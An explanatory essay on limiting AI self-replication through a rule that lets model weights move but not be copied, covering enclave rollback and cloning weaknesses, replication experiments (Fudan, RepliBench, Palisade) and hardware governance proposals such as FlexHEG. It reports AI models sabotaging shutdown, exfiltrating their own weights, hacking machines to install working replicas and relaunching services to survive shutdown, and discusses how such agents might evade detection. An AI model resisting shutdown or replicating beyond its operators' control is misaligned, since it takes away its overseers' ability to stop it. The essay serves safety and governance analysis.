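# Letting AI model weights move but not be copied, as a safeguard against self-replication

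## What it means for a model to move without being copied

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit until the model's answers are good, and the final weights hold what the model has learned. A fairly ordinary program runs the model by loading the weights into memory and combining them with the user's text, which is also turned into numbers, to compute a reply. Anyone can rewrite that program, but the weights are expensive to produce, and whoever can read all of them can run the model.

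*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a set of experiments, contrasts two ways an AI system can reproduce: it can pass down a recipe from which each generation trains its weights from scratch, or it can copy its model file and skip training. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could in principle copy its file onto machines its developers do not control. Switching off the original would then not stop the copies.

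One proposed safeguard would let model weights be moved but not copied. An instance is one running copy of a model. A single-instance rule allows only one usable copy at any time, so moving the model has to disable the original. A looser counted-instance rule allows up to a fixed number of approved copies.

The rule is about usable copies because a file on a disk does nothing until it is run. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) counts an attempt as replication only if the AI system also starts the replica as a service that can take instructions. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the weights, the prompts and the harness all have to reach the new machine. The harness is the software through which a model runs commands and uses tools. A stray copy may happen to be unusable, for example because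 its machine has too little memory, but the rule would require every stray copy to be deliberately made unusable.

### What the rule is meant to change

Suppose every copy of a model makes one more copy in each period, which could be an hour or a month. Starting from one copy, there are 2^t copies after t periods, or 1,024 after ten. A model that can only move may be somewhere else after ten periods, but there is still only one copy. These numbers are illustrative. Measured replication rates depend on the model and the target, and real growth would eventually run short of suitable machines.

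| Periods | Every attempt succeeds | Half of attempts succeed (average) | At most eight copies | Move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.4 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.6 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 58 | 8 | 1 |

When some copying attempts fail, the number of copies grows more slowly but keeps growing. A safeguard that only makes copying harder therefore delays the growth, while a working limit on the number of copies stops it.

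The single-instance rule also prohibits backups. If each move carries a 10% risk of losing the model, its chance of surviving ten moves is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That helps anyone who wants to shut the model down, but it is a problem for a business that depends on it. A single leak can also grow quickly. If one copy escapes the rule at the end of period three and the number of escaped copies doubles every period after that, there will be 128 by the end of period ten.

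What counts as "the model" is less obvious than the table suggests. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, leaves open whether all copies of one set of weights amount to a single agent. The rule works either way because it is based on the number of usable copies. The paper also discusses tests that bear on how a model might react to such a rule. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's older o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, and resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down the machine rather than the model. The researchers also tried a prompt stating that the computer hosted the model's only copy, which would always be true under a single-instance rule. The paper takes these tests as a sign that at least some models act as if their copies mattered to them.

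### Moving a file means copying it

GNU's *mv* is the usual command for moving files on Linux. According to its manual, *mv* normally just renames the file and leaves the data where they are. This works only within one file system, which roughly means one drive. To move a file to another file system, *mv* copies it and then removes the original if the copy succeeded. The "no-copy" option prevents this copying, so moves to another file system fail.

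When a file is moved between machines in the ordinary way, two complete copies exist until the original is deleted. Anyone who stops the process at that point, or skips the deletion, keeps both. Even after deletion, data can leave traces on a drive that someone may be able to recover, as Kissel, Scholl and colleagues (2006) warn in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide's current revision defines thorough erasure as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", which is weaker than making it impossible. A distant recipient usually has only the sender's word that the original was deleted at all.

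A more general obstacle is that a computer can copy any ordinary data it can read. In *CRYPTO-GRAM, May 15, 2001*, the security expert Bruce Schneier told the music and film industries that nobody could make digital files uncopyable "any more than water can be made not wet". Encryption alone doesn't change this. A DVD player has to decrypt a film to show it, and pirates took the film after that step. Tygar and Yee, who worked on secure hardware in the Dyad project at Carnegie Mellon University, described the same problem with commercial software. The user's machine must hold the decrypted program in memory to run it, and a user who controls the machine can read that memory. The same is true of weights whenever a normal computer runs a model.

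Physics does offer one kind of information that resists copying. As Sattath (2022), in *Uncloneable Cryptography*, explains, quantum mechanics rules out any process that turns one unknown quantum state into two identical ones, and cryptographers have built schemes for unforgeable money and copy-protected programs on that fact. Today's weights are ordinary data, though. For ordinary software, *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (2024) describes an unavoidable choice. The owner can hand the software out, after which users can copy it as often as they like, or can keep it and answer queries, which means contact with the owner at every use. Companies that offer their models only over the internet answer queries. (Even then distillation, training another model on the answers, can carry off some of the ability.)

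Something other than the weights therefore has to be unique. It could be a secret key needed to decrypt the weights, a counter that exposes outdated data, a physical device, or a register, meaning a trusted service or shared ledger that records which instance is valid.

*One-Time Programs*, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, shows how little hardware this can take. The paper describes a program that can run only once. Software alone cannot enforce that limit, because the user can copy the program before running it. Their solution leaves the software open to read and copy, but adds small memory devices that each hold two keys. When the user enters a single bit, 0 or 1, the device releases the matching key and the other becomes permanently unavailable. Extra copies of the software don't allow extra runs, because they all need keys from the same used devices. The solution still depends on physical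 assumptions, above all that nobody can reset the one bit in each device that marks it as used.

A key is data too, so anyone who can read it can copy it. The key protects the weights only while some hardware uses it without revealing it.

### Spending the same coin twice

Designers of digital money faced this problem long before anyone worried about copying AI models. A digital coin is data, so its owner can keep a copy after spending it. Tygar and Yee describe a simple version in which a user saves the computer's state, spends the money, then restores the saved state and has the money again. A user can also spend the same coin twice when a network fails, by using it in two parts of the network that can't communicate with each other.

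One remedy is a central register. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the paper that introduced the cryptocurrency, starts with a mint that checks every payment and tracks which came first. Because the whole system then depends on the company running the mint, Nakamoto proposes a public record of all payments instead, with a method for getting the participants to agree on their order. In both systems, somebody has to know about every payment to be sure that an earlier one did not happen.

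Tygar and Yee put the money into secure coprocessors instead, shielded modules that erase their secrets when someone tries to break in. A payment between two modules must either succeed completely or fail completely, because one that stops halfway would destroy money or duplicate it. Moving a model under a single-instance rule has the same requirement, since a half-finished move can leave no usable copy or two usable copies. They also saw that backups, which let honest users recover their balance after a breakdown, could let a dishonest user back up the money, spend it, and then wreck the module on purpose to claim it again.

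The comparison with coins breaks down in one respect, because a copied model works without anyone's acceptance. A coin is worth something only if another person accepts it, so a duplicate is worthless when the shop checks the register and refuses it. A copied model with readable weights runs just as well on a machine that never checks the register. A register can therefore limit copies only if it also controls something a copy needs in order to run, such as the decryption key.

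### A wallet inside an enclave

Most of the hardware proposals use the same few terms, which are easiest to learn from an example in which a wallet program holds ten digital coins on a computer whose owner wants to cheat.

The wallet runs in a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a part of the processor whose memory the machine's other software, including its operating system, cannot read. The owner can start and stop the wallet but cannot look inside it or edit the balance. In Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the hardware blocks such access and encrypts enclave data whenever it leaves the processor.

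A shop wants to know that the wallet is real and hasn't been tampered with. It can check this through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about which software is running inside the enclave and the shop verifies the signature.

*Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues, 2018) points out that an enclave's memory does not survive a shutdown. The wallet therefore has to save its balance to disk. It seals the balance, which means encrypting it so that only that enclave, usually only on that machine, can read it again. The owner now has a file recording a balance of ten coins, but can't read or alter it.

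But the owner can keep the old file. After the owner spends all ten coins, the wallet seals a new file with a balance of zero. The owner then restarts the wallet and loads the old file. Restarting an enclave from an older saved state is called a rollback. The old file is genuine and decrypts correctly, so without a further check, the wallet shows a balance of ten coins again.

The usual check is a monotonic counter, which is protected and can only go up. Each time the wallet seals its balance, it raises the counter and writes the new number into the file. The old file carries the number 1 while the counter stands at 2, so the wallet rejects it. But Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) note in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* that SGX has no hardware counters available in the cloud.

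Cloning means running a second enclave that holds the same secrets as the first. Suppose the owner starts the wallet program twice on the same machine before spending anything. The sealing key depends on the machine and the program, which are the same for both wallets, so both can open the file. The file's number is still current, so the counter check passes, and there are now two wallets with ten coins each. Attestation does not detect the clone, because it certifies which program is running, and both wallets run the same one.

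The wallet's problems also apply when it holds the key to a model's weights instead of coins. A rollback can restore an instance that a move was supposed to disable, and a clone is a second usable copy.

### Three adversaries

How well any of this works depends on who is trying to get around it.

The model can act only through software. It can run whatever commands its harness allows, look for security holes, and send data over whatever connections it finds. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* divides self-replication into hacking a target machine, copying the weights and harness there, and getting the model to run. An enclave that hides its secrets even from the operating system could protect them from a model that has taken over everything else on the machine, provided the enclave's own software has no exploitable flaw. The model also can't operate a physical switch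 or alter a one-way cable unless it persuades a person to help.

A person who controls the machine, such as its owner, a cloud company or one of the company's administrators, is much harder to stop. Alder and colleagues assume an opponent like this, who has physical access to the hardware, controls the operating system, and can read and change all network traffic. Such a person can restore old files, start clones and cut the connection to a register. In *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, Schneier thought that software limits could not stop a skilled user on that user's own computer, and that secure hardware might delay professional pirates for a few years. He was writing around 2000 about films and e-books, where a break cost the publisher some sales. A delay of a few years could be worth more for a model that will soon be obsolete.

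Conventional security is aimed at an outside thief, who starts with no access and wants to leave with a readable file. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, recommends encrypting the weights, restricting them to authorised staff and storing them on secure servers instead of local devices. These measures do less against an administrator who is already authorised, or a model running under an account that has permission to read the model's weights.

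A thief needs to succeed only once, because the stolen weights are then ordinary data on someone else's computer, where no counter or register applies. The same is true of open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the day they are released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts these models only a few months behind closed systems in ability.

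## Experiments in which AI agents copied models to new machines

Most of the evidence that AI models can copy themselves comes from open-weight models. Researchers can give such a model access to its own weights and see what it does with them, which outsiders can't do with a model that a company keeps on its own servers. The experiments test agents, each made up of a model and its harness.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), researchers at Fudan University reported that AI systems had made complete copies of themselves. They gave 32 models the same general-purpose harness and, in ten trials each, told each model to replicate itself, without explaining how. A replica counted only if it could do everything the original could and would keep running if the original stopped. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The success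 rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

The Fudan team divided replication into four steps: getting access to the target machine, transferring the weights and code, starting the model there, and starting the agent program that takes instructions. The agents already had permission to use the target, so they did not have to hack it. The team mostly left out closed models such as OpenAI's o1. An agent built on o1 could copy its harness, but the replica would still send every query to OpenAI's servers and would stop working when OpenAI switched those servers off.

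Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, cover more of what a model would need outside a laboratory. Their tests, written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, divide replication into four abilities:

- obtaining the model's weights
- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power
- getting a copy to run on new machines
- persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and avoiding a return to human control

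The tests measure each ability separately. A model that fails one probably can't replicate in the wild, but passing them all would not prove that it can. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

The tasks on obtaining weights come closest to testing a copying limit. In one group, the agent has to send a set of weights to another server despite protections of varying strength, including encryption. Models could do this when the security was simple, but according to the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* summary, they still struggled with more realistic defences.

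By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had results going back to early 2023. On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were good at obtaining money and computing power, but weaker at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions at that point.

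### The Palisade experiment

In May 2026, Palisade Research combined the break-in and the copying in a single test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each run starts with an agent on a machine that also holds a set of weights. A second machine runs a web application in which the researchers have planted a security flaw. They give the agent a single prompt to break into the second machine and install a working copy of the model and its harness there, and no human helps after that.

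The researchers tracked eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying. A run counted as a success only if the replica answered requests on the new machine. The replica didn't have to replicate again; the researchers tested that separately.

| Agent's model | Weights it installed | Working replicas, leaving out refusals | Rate | Rate with refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
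| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
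| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Claude models come from Anthropic, GPT models from OpenAI, and the open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Some models refused in most of their runs, including GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82. Excluding refusals makes sense for a test of ability, since a model trying to spread would have no reason to refuse, but it makes the samples small. With 36 runs each, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4. Even so, the increase from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

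The milestones also show where runs failed.

| Agent's model | Runs without a refusal | Controlled the target | Found the weights | Got the weights onto the target | Working replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 27 | 16 |

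A limit on copying would affect the last two columns. Transferring the weights was the main obstacle for Opus 4, but Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B got them onto the target every time they found them. This is unsurprising, because the weights were ordinary files on a machine that the agent was free to use. Under a single-instance rule, the agent could still transfer the file, but the run would either fail at the last step or end with one working copy instead of two.

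### A chain of copies

Palisade's researchers also tested whether a replica could attack the next machine. They saved the state of a target where replication had succeeded and started a new run from it. Again excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The replicas were still good at breaking in, and most failures happened during copying.

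One run used Qwen3.6-27B on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one prompt to the agent in Canada. It broke into the American machine, copied its weights and harness there, started the replica and passed on the prompt. That replica did the same to the machine in Finland, and the Finnish replica did the same to the one in India. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last replica was working and could have continued.

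That left four working copies in four countries. An effective single-instance rule would have left only one, in India. That copy would still have been on a machine used without its owner's permission, but the people trying to shut it down would have had to find one machine instead of four.

Palisade also published a simulator that applies the measured speeds and success rates to an unlimited supply of equally weak targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus reaches 13,000 replicas within twelve hours in the simulation, which is a doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers present this as an upper limit. Real targets would run out or resist long before then.

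### Claude and GPT installed someone else's weights

None of the Claude or GPT agents copied itself. Their weights were on company servers, and the agents could use the models only over the internet. Min explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the companies' model files are not publicly available for transfer. The researchers therefore put the weights of Qwen3.5-122B on the starting machine and told Claude and GPT to install those. The 81% figure measures how well Opus 4.6 could break into a vulnerable machine and set up another company's model there.

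A single-instance rule for Claude's weights would not have prevented any of those 29 successes. A rule for Qwen's weights would have come too late, since anyone can already download them. In a minority of successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, instead of copying the local file. The Palisade paper notes that nobody had suggested this.

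How much this matters depends on why a misaligned model would want copies. A replica running Qwen has the abilities and tendencies that Qwen's training produced. It is not a second Claude, and creating it would not count as self-replication under the Fudan definition, which requires a copy to have the same functions as the original. A model trying to preserve itself would gain little from such a replica, but one that needed many helpers for a task could put the task in their prompt, and a weaker open-weight model might be good enough for that. Palisade's researchers list "model substitution" among the ways a rogue system could spread more easily.

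These runs also provide little evidence about whether Opus 4.6 could take Claude's weights from Anthropic. The weight-stealing tasks in RepliBench are better evidence, but the published results are for models from 2025. The rule against copying is most useful for a closed model with abilities that no open-weight model matches, as long as its weights stay secret. After a leak, it would be hard to start counting copies. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers weights that have reached only a limited group. According to the paper, authorities might still stop them from spreading further, but it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

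An agent may also be able to multiply without sending a file to another machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process was gradually shutting down an agent's service. The agent launched a new service from the same software image, a stored package containing a program and what it needs to run. If the image includes the weights, every launch adds a usable copy. A limit on copying would then have to cover launches as well as moves between machines.

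### Planted flaws and visible traffic

Outside experts found the result less alarming than the headlines suggested. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that the researchers told the models to replicate and directed them at machines with deliberate flaws. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine.

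The agents were told to replicate, which is a fair objection to some of the headlines but less so to the study. The Palisade paper measures only the ability to replicate, not the tendency to try, and it cites mixed evidence on that tendency. The AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. In an earlier experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, against 0.5% in the comparison group.

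A high replication score alone is weak evidence of how likely a model is to use that ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, ran 13 models through simulated scenarios in which an agent pursues a harmful aim while avoiding a monitor. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often.

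Palisade's researchers largely concede the objection about the planted flaws. Each target had one easy flaw and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a real system might have. The prompt named the target, so the agents never had to find one. A real target would also need GPUs, the processors that run large models, with enough memory for the weights. The researchers think that finding reachable, weakly defended machines of this kind is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. They respond that hacking ability is improving anyway, and that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. This response is reasonable, but the success rates still can't be read as the odds of a successful attack on a company with decent security.

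The other objection is that model weights are too large to spread easily. Sending the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, which take up about 119 gigabytes, would use all of a one-gigabit-per-second connection for around 16 minutes. Jeff Watkins, an AI officer at a consultancy, told Live Science that copying a full language model is nothing like sending a small worm across a network, and that something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate yet. *Self-Replicating Language Models* likewise predicts that attempts to spread a current model covertly would be easy to detect, unless better hardware and algorithms change this.

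Palisade's researchers agree that defenders could in principle detect a replicating agent by its large transfers and unusual GPU activity, but doubt that they would do so quickly enough. The agents transferred the weights in several ways and set up each replica differently, and companies that work with AI routinely move large model files. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation takes 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a report by the security firm Mandiant.

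The 10-day figure covers intrusions in general, though. A company guarding one valuable set of weights knows which file to watch and can limit how much data leaves its network. The argument is stronger for the machines that receive the copies, because their owners may not know to look for a model.

Size is also becoming less of an obstacle. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU that rents for one or two dollars an hour, did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B.

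### Later experiments in 2026

A month after the Palisade study, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released an agent built on a small open-weight model into an isolated network of 33 machines for seven days. It spread to 20.4 machines on average, in some runs through seven generations of copies. As in the Palisade study, the researchers had planted a flaw in every machine and installed no active defences. They had also given the agent ready-made tools for copying itself, because it made too many mistakes without them.

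Most of those 20 machines did not hold a copy of the weights. Only five of the 33 counted as GPU machines, and an infected machine without a GPU sent its queries to one that could run the model. Even on the GPU machines, the main runs relied on a shared pool of processors, so Guan and colleagues tested installing the model in a separate experiment, where it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts. A single-instance rule limits only the number of copies of the weights, and a network like this can have several times as many agents as usable copies.

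In October 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) is relevant to what a model could do if it couldn't copy its weights. Arend Hintze asked nine leading models to write a program that trains a tiny language model, which then reproduces the program to start the next generation. Five succeeded, producing replicas that replicated in turn. But these tiny models had at most about 1.2 million parameters and did nothing except reproduce.

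Hintze then tried the same idea with Qwen3-0.6B, a real but very small language model. The parent generated text for its successor to learn from, which took billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and days of GPU time. The successor learned to reproduce the program almost exactly but picked up only part of what its parent knew. Hintze concludes that replicating a large model by teaching is technically and economically infeasible for now.

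## A 2026 proposal for a single-instance rule

In Palisade's experiment, a copied model would run on any machine with enough memory. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes that the most capable models should run only on hardware that can prove what it is running. Much of his paper concerns access to AI in poorer countries. He argues that restrictions on open-weight models push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. He thinks governments should instead let the weights circulate and build safeguards into the chips that run them.

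He suggests starting with three rules:

- Developers log every training run above a set amount of computation. The hardware signs a record of how much computation the run used and which chips took part.
- Models above a second, higher threshold, roughly the level of today's most capable systems, have "single-instance semantics". Operators must tie each of these models to attested instances, so that nobody can replicate it without authorisation.
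- Chips report at regular intervals that they still comply. A chip that misses its check-in loses some of its capabilities but does not shut down immediately.

The second rule is two sentences long. Gomes does not give a figure for the threshold, say who approves an instance, explain how the original stops working after a move, or mention backups. It is also unclear whether he means a single instance. The rule's name suggests so, but its text refers to "attested deployment instances" in the plural and forbids only "unauthorized replication", which would allow any number of authorised copies. Gomes also writes that his rules do not restrict how anyone deploys a model, but a strict limit of one instance would.

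The threshold is based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. Gomes criticises the EU's AI Act for relying on the same measure, because some of the most dangerous changes to a model need very little compute. He cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undermined a model's safeguards. His own rule does not specify whether a model altered that slightly still counts as the same model. The rule would also not cover smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests, would presumably fall well below a threshold set for the most capable systems.

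Gomes lists five threats, and a model that copies itself is not one of them. He proposes single-instance enforcement to counter people who secretly run a model on many machines. A rule that worked against people with physical access to the chips should also work against a model that can act only through software. But the rule partly conflicts with his case for open weights, because people could download a model above the threshold but would need approval to run it.

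Gomes calls TALOS and Keyfort, two existing research systems for moving programs between secure enclaves, "part of the technical foundation" for his proposal. The chips would follow the FlexHEG design or a similar one.

### A second processor beside each AI chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG)* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) describes an AI chip that shares a sealed box with a second processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this second processor, which can read, block or encrypt it. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, for example, the second processor would count the calculations behind each intermediate result and block any step that exceeded the limit.

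The designers call the box a secure enclosure. It is a physical container with sensors, not a secure enclave. In one version, a fine wire mesh surrounds the contents, and cutting it changes its electrical resistance, which sets off an alarm. The alarm wipes the secrets on both chips and permanently disables the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone unplugs the machine, and losing battery power also sets off the alarm.

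New rules arrive as software updates. The second processor accepts an update only if enough of the authorised parties, such as a group of governments, have signed it. A chip stops working if it goes too long without an update, perhaps three months. The version Gomes cites, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, keeps the same two parts and makes the whole design open source so that countries that distrust each other can inspect it.

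*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a shorter memo from August 2024, lists rules that such chips could enforce. One would require developers to encrypt model weights so that only other FlexHEG chips, or only specific ones, can use them. The longer report gives a reason for each version. If every FlexHEG chip can decrypt the weights, a developer can release a model to the public while keeping its safeguards in place. If only certain chips can, a company can send its model to customers in a form that is useless to thieves.

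The first version comes close to the governed openness that Gomes wants, and the second is closer to his single-instance rule. Neither limits copies by itself. Anyone can duplicate the encrypted file, and if ten customers own approved chips, there can be ten or more usable copies. The list of chips controls where the model can run, but a single-instance rule would also require the old chip to lose access when a new one gains it.

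The enclosure is the more familiar half of the design, since IBM already sells small security processors in tamper-detecting cases with the highest US government rating. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 700-watt chip cooled through two centimetres of solid copper would run about 42°C hotter than the outside of the box. They expect engineers to solve this, perhaps with liquid cooling inside the box. They are less sure whether a determined government could break into the best enclosures, or what each break-in would cost.

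### Chips that need fresh licences

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, across the chip instead of relying on one guarded box. Each block controls something the chip needs to work, such as part of its addition circuitry, and disables it unless the block has recently received a licence.

The steps are the same for every block:

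1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops the circuit it controls.

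The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. A saved licence is genuine, like the old wallet file in the rollback example, but it was issued for a number that the block no longer accepts. The numbers are 128 bits long, and Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10^25.

To shut down a chip, the issuer stops sending it licences, because nobody can reliably send an off signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room. An intruder would have to defeat most of the blocks separately without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Each block needs only a public key to check signatures, so it contains no secret to steal.

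A thief who had the issuer's secret key could sign unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, points out that whoever holds the signing key is in effect the governing authority, whatever the official arrangements are.

Petrie's licences apply to chips, whichever model is running, so a licensed chip could run an approved model, a stolen one or a second copy. He mentions licences for specific weights as future work. The licences in *Resourced Authority* do specify a model and a period of validity, but the paper is a formal model of such a system, and the system would rely on FlexHEG-type hardware to enforce the licences.

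### How much of this exists

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. As of April 2026, FlexHEG and embedded off-switches were in the "requires R&D" group, which covers technically plausible ideas with no working prototype. The 2024 memo had expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues did report work on a demonstration unit made from ordinary parts for less than $5,000, but they did not intend it to meet their full security requirements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), their later technical report, still lists the enclosure and the processor as future work.

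Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Counting from April 2026, enough chips would be in use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Substantial problems remain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists among them resistance to attack by governments, protection of the chip owner's private data, and cost. Some funding has come from philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) invited research proposals on FlexHEG, and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers between $2 million and $10 million for designs and prototypes of related hardware.

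A simpler and more developed mechanism checks roughly where a chip is. The chip answers a signal from a server at a known location, and because the reply can't travel faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations of such checks on H100s. They could help find a smuggled chip, but they don't show which models it runs.

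Ansari also thinks governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. That may be enough for a treaty on training runs, where inspectors can respond after a violation. It protects weights much less well, because by the time a broken seal shows that someone may have taken them, usable copies may already be running elsewhere.

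### From one instance to a fixed number

Even with perfect hardware, a strict single-instance rule would clash with the way companies provide AI. Suppose one instance can handle 200 conversations at once, and a provider has a million users at its busiest hour. The provider needs 5,000 instances. With only one, it could serve 200 of the million. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

A workable rule would therefore count instances. Say the limit for this provider is 5,000, and the hardware enforces it perfectly.

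| What happens | Approved instances running | Would the limit stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider starts its 5,000th instance | 5,000 | No, this is allowed |
| An agent copies the weights to a rented server and tries to start a 5,001st instance | 5,000 | Yes |
| A customer uses an approved instance to write malware | 5,000 | No |
| An approved instance breaks into another company's network | 5,000 | No |
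| The provider needs only 4,200 instances at night, and an intruder gets approval for another | 4,201 | No, because 800 places are free |

The limit blocks additional copies but does not prevent misuse of approved ones, and a misaligned model with 5,000 approved instances would already have plenty of copies. The main benefit is that developers could still switch off every usable copy, because each would be on a machine they know about. That benefit disappears if an intruder can get approval for a machine of their own, even if the total stays within the limit.

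Broken machines make copies harder to count. If 1% of the 5,000 fail every day, the provider will want to start 50 replacements a day. Approving them immediately means assuming that none of the broken machines, which would number 1,500 over a month, will come back with a working copy. Waiting for proof that each old copy is gone leaves the service short of working copies. Tygar and Yee's deliberately wrecked payment modules posed the same problem.

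Backups are easier to allow under a counted rule, since an encrypted backup is not an instance until approved hardware starts it. Petrie and colleagues mention backups that only the original cluster, a group of linked chips, can decrypt. Such a backup would help after a software failure but not after a fire that destroyed the cluster. A provider that wanted protection against both would need a second site with permission to decrypt the weights, and the register would have to keep the two sites' combined instances within the limit.

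### Gomes's objections to his own proposal

Gomes expects older chips to remain in use for years, leaving much of the world's computing power outside the rules, but argues that regulation does not need to cover everything from the start. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the phase-out of leaded petrol both allowed long transitions while holding new production to a stricter standard. If every new AI chip has the safeguards, the share of chips without them will shrink.

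The comparison works better for pollution than for copying. Cutting emissions by three quarters brings much of the benefit, but a copied model needs only one suitable machine. If there are a million older chips and manufacturers add a million governed ones each year, the older chips fall to a quarter of the total after three years, but there are still a million of them. Smuggling adds to the problem. Gomes cites a US case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months.

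He could make a better reply by pointing to encryption. If a developer trains a model on governed chips and the model's weights never leave them unencrypted, the older chips can't run it, however many there are. The older chips could still run any model whose weights leak, and every open-weight model already released.

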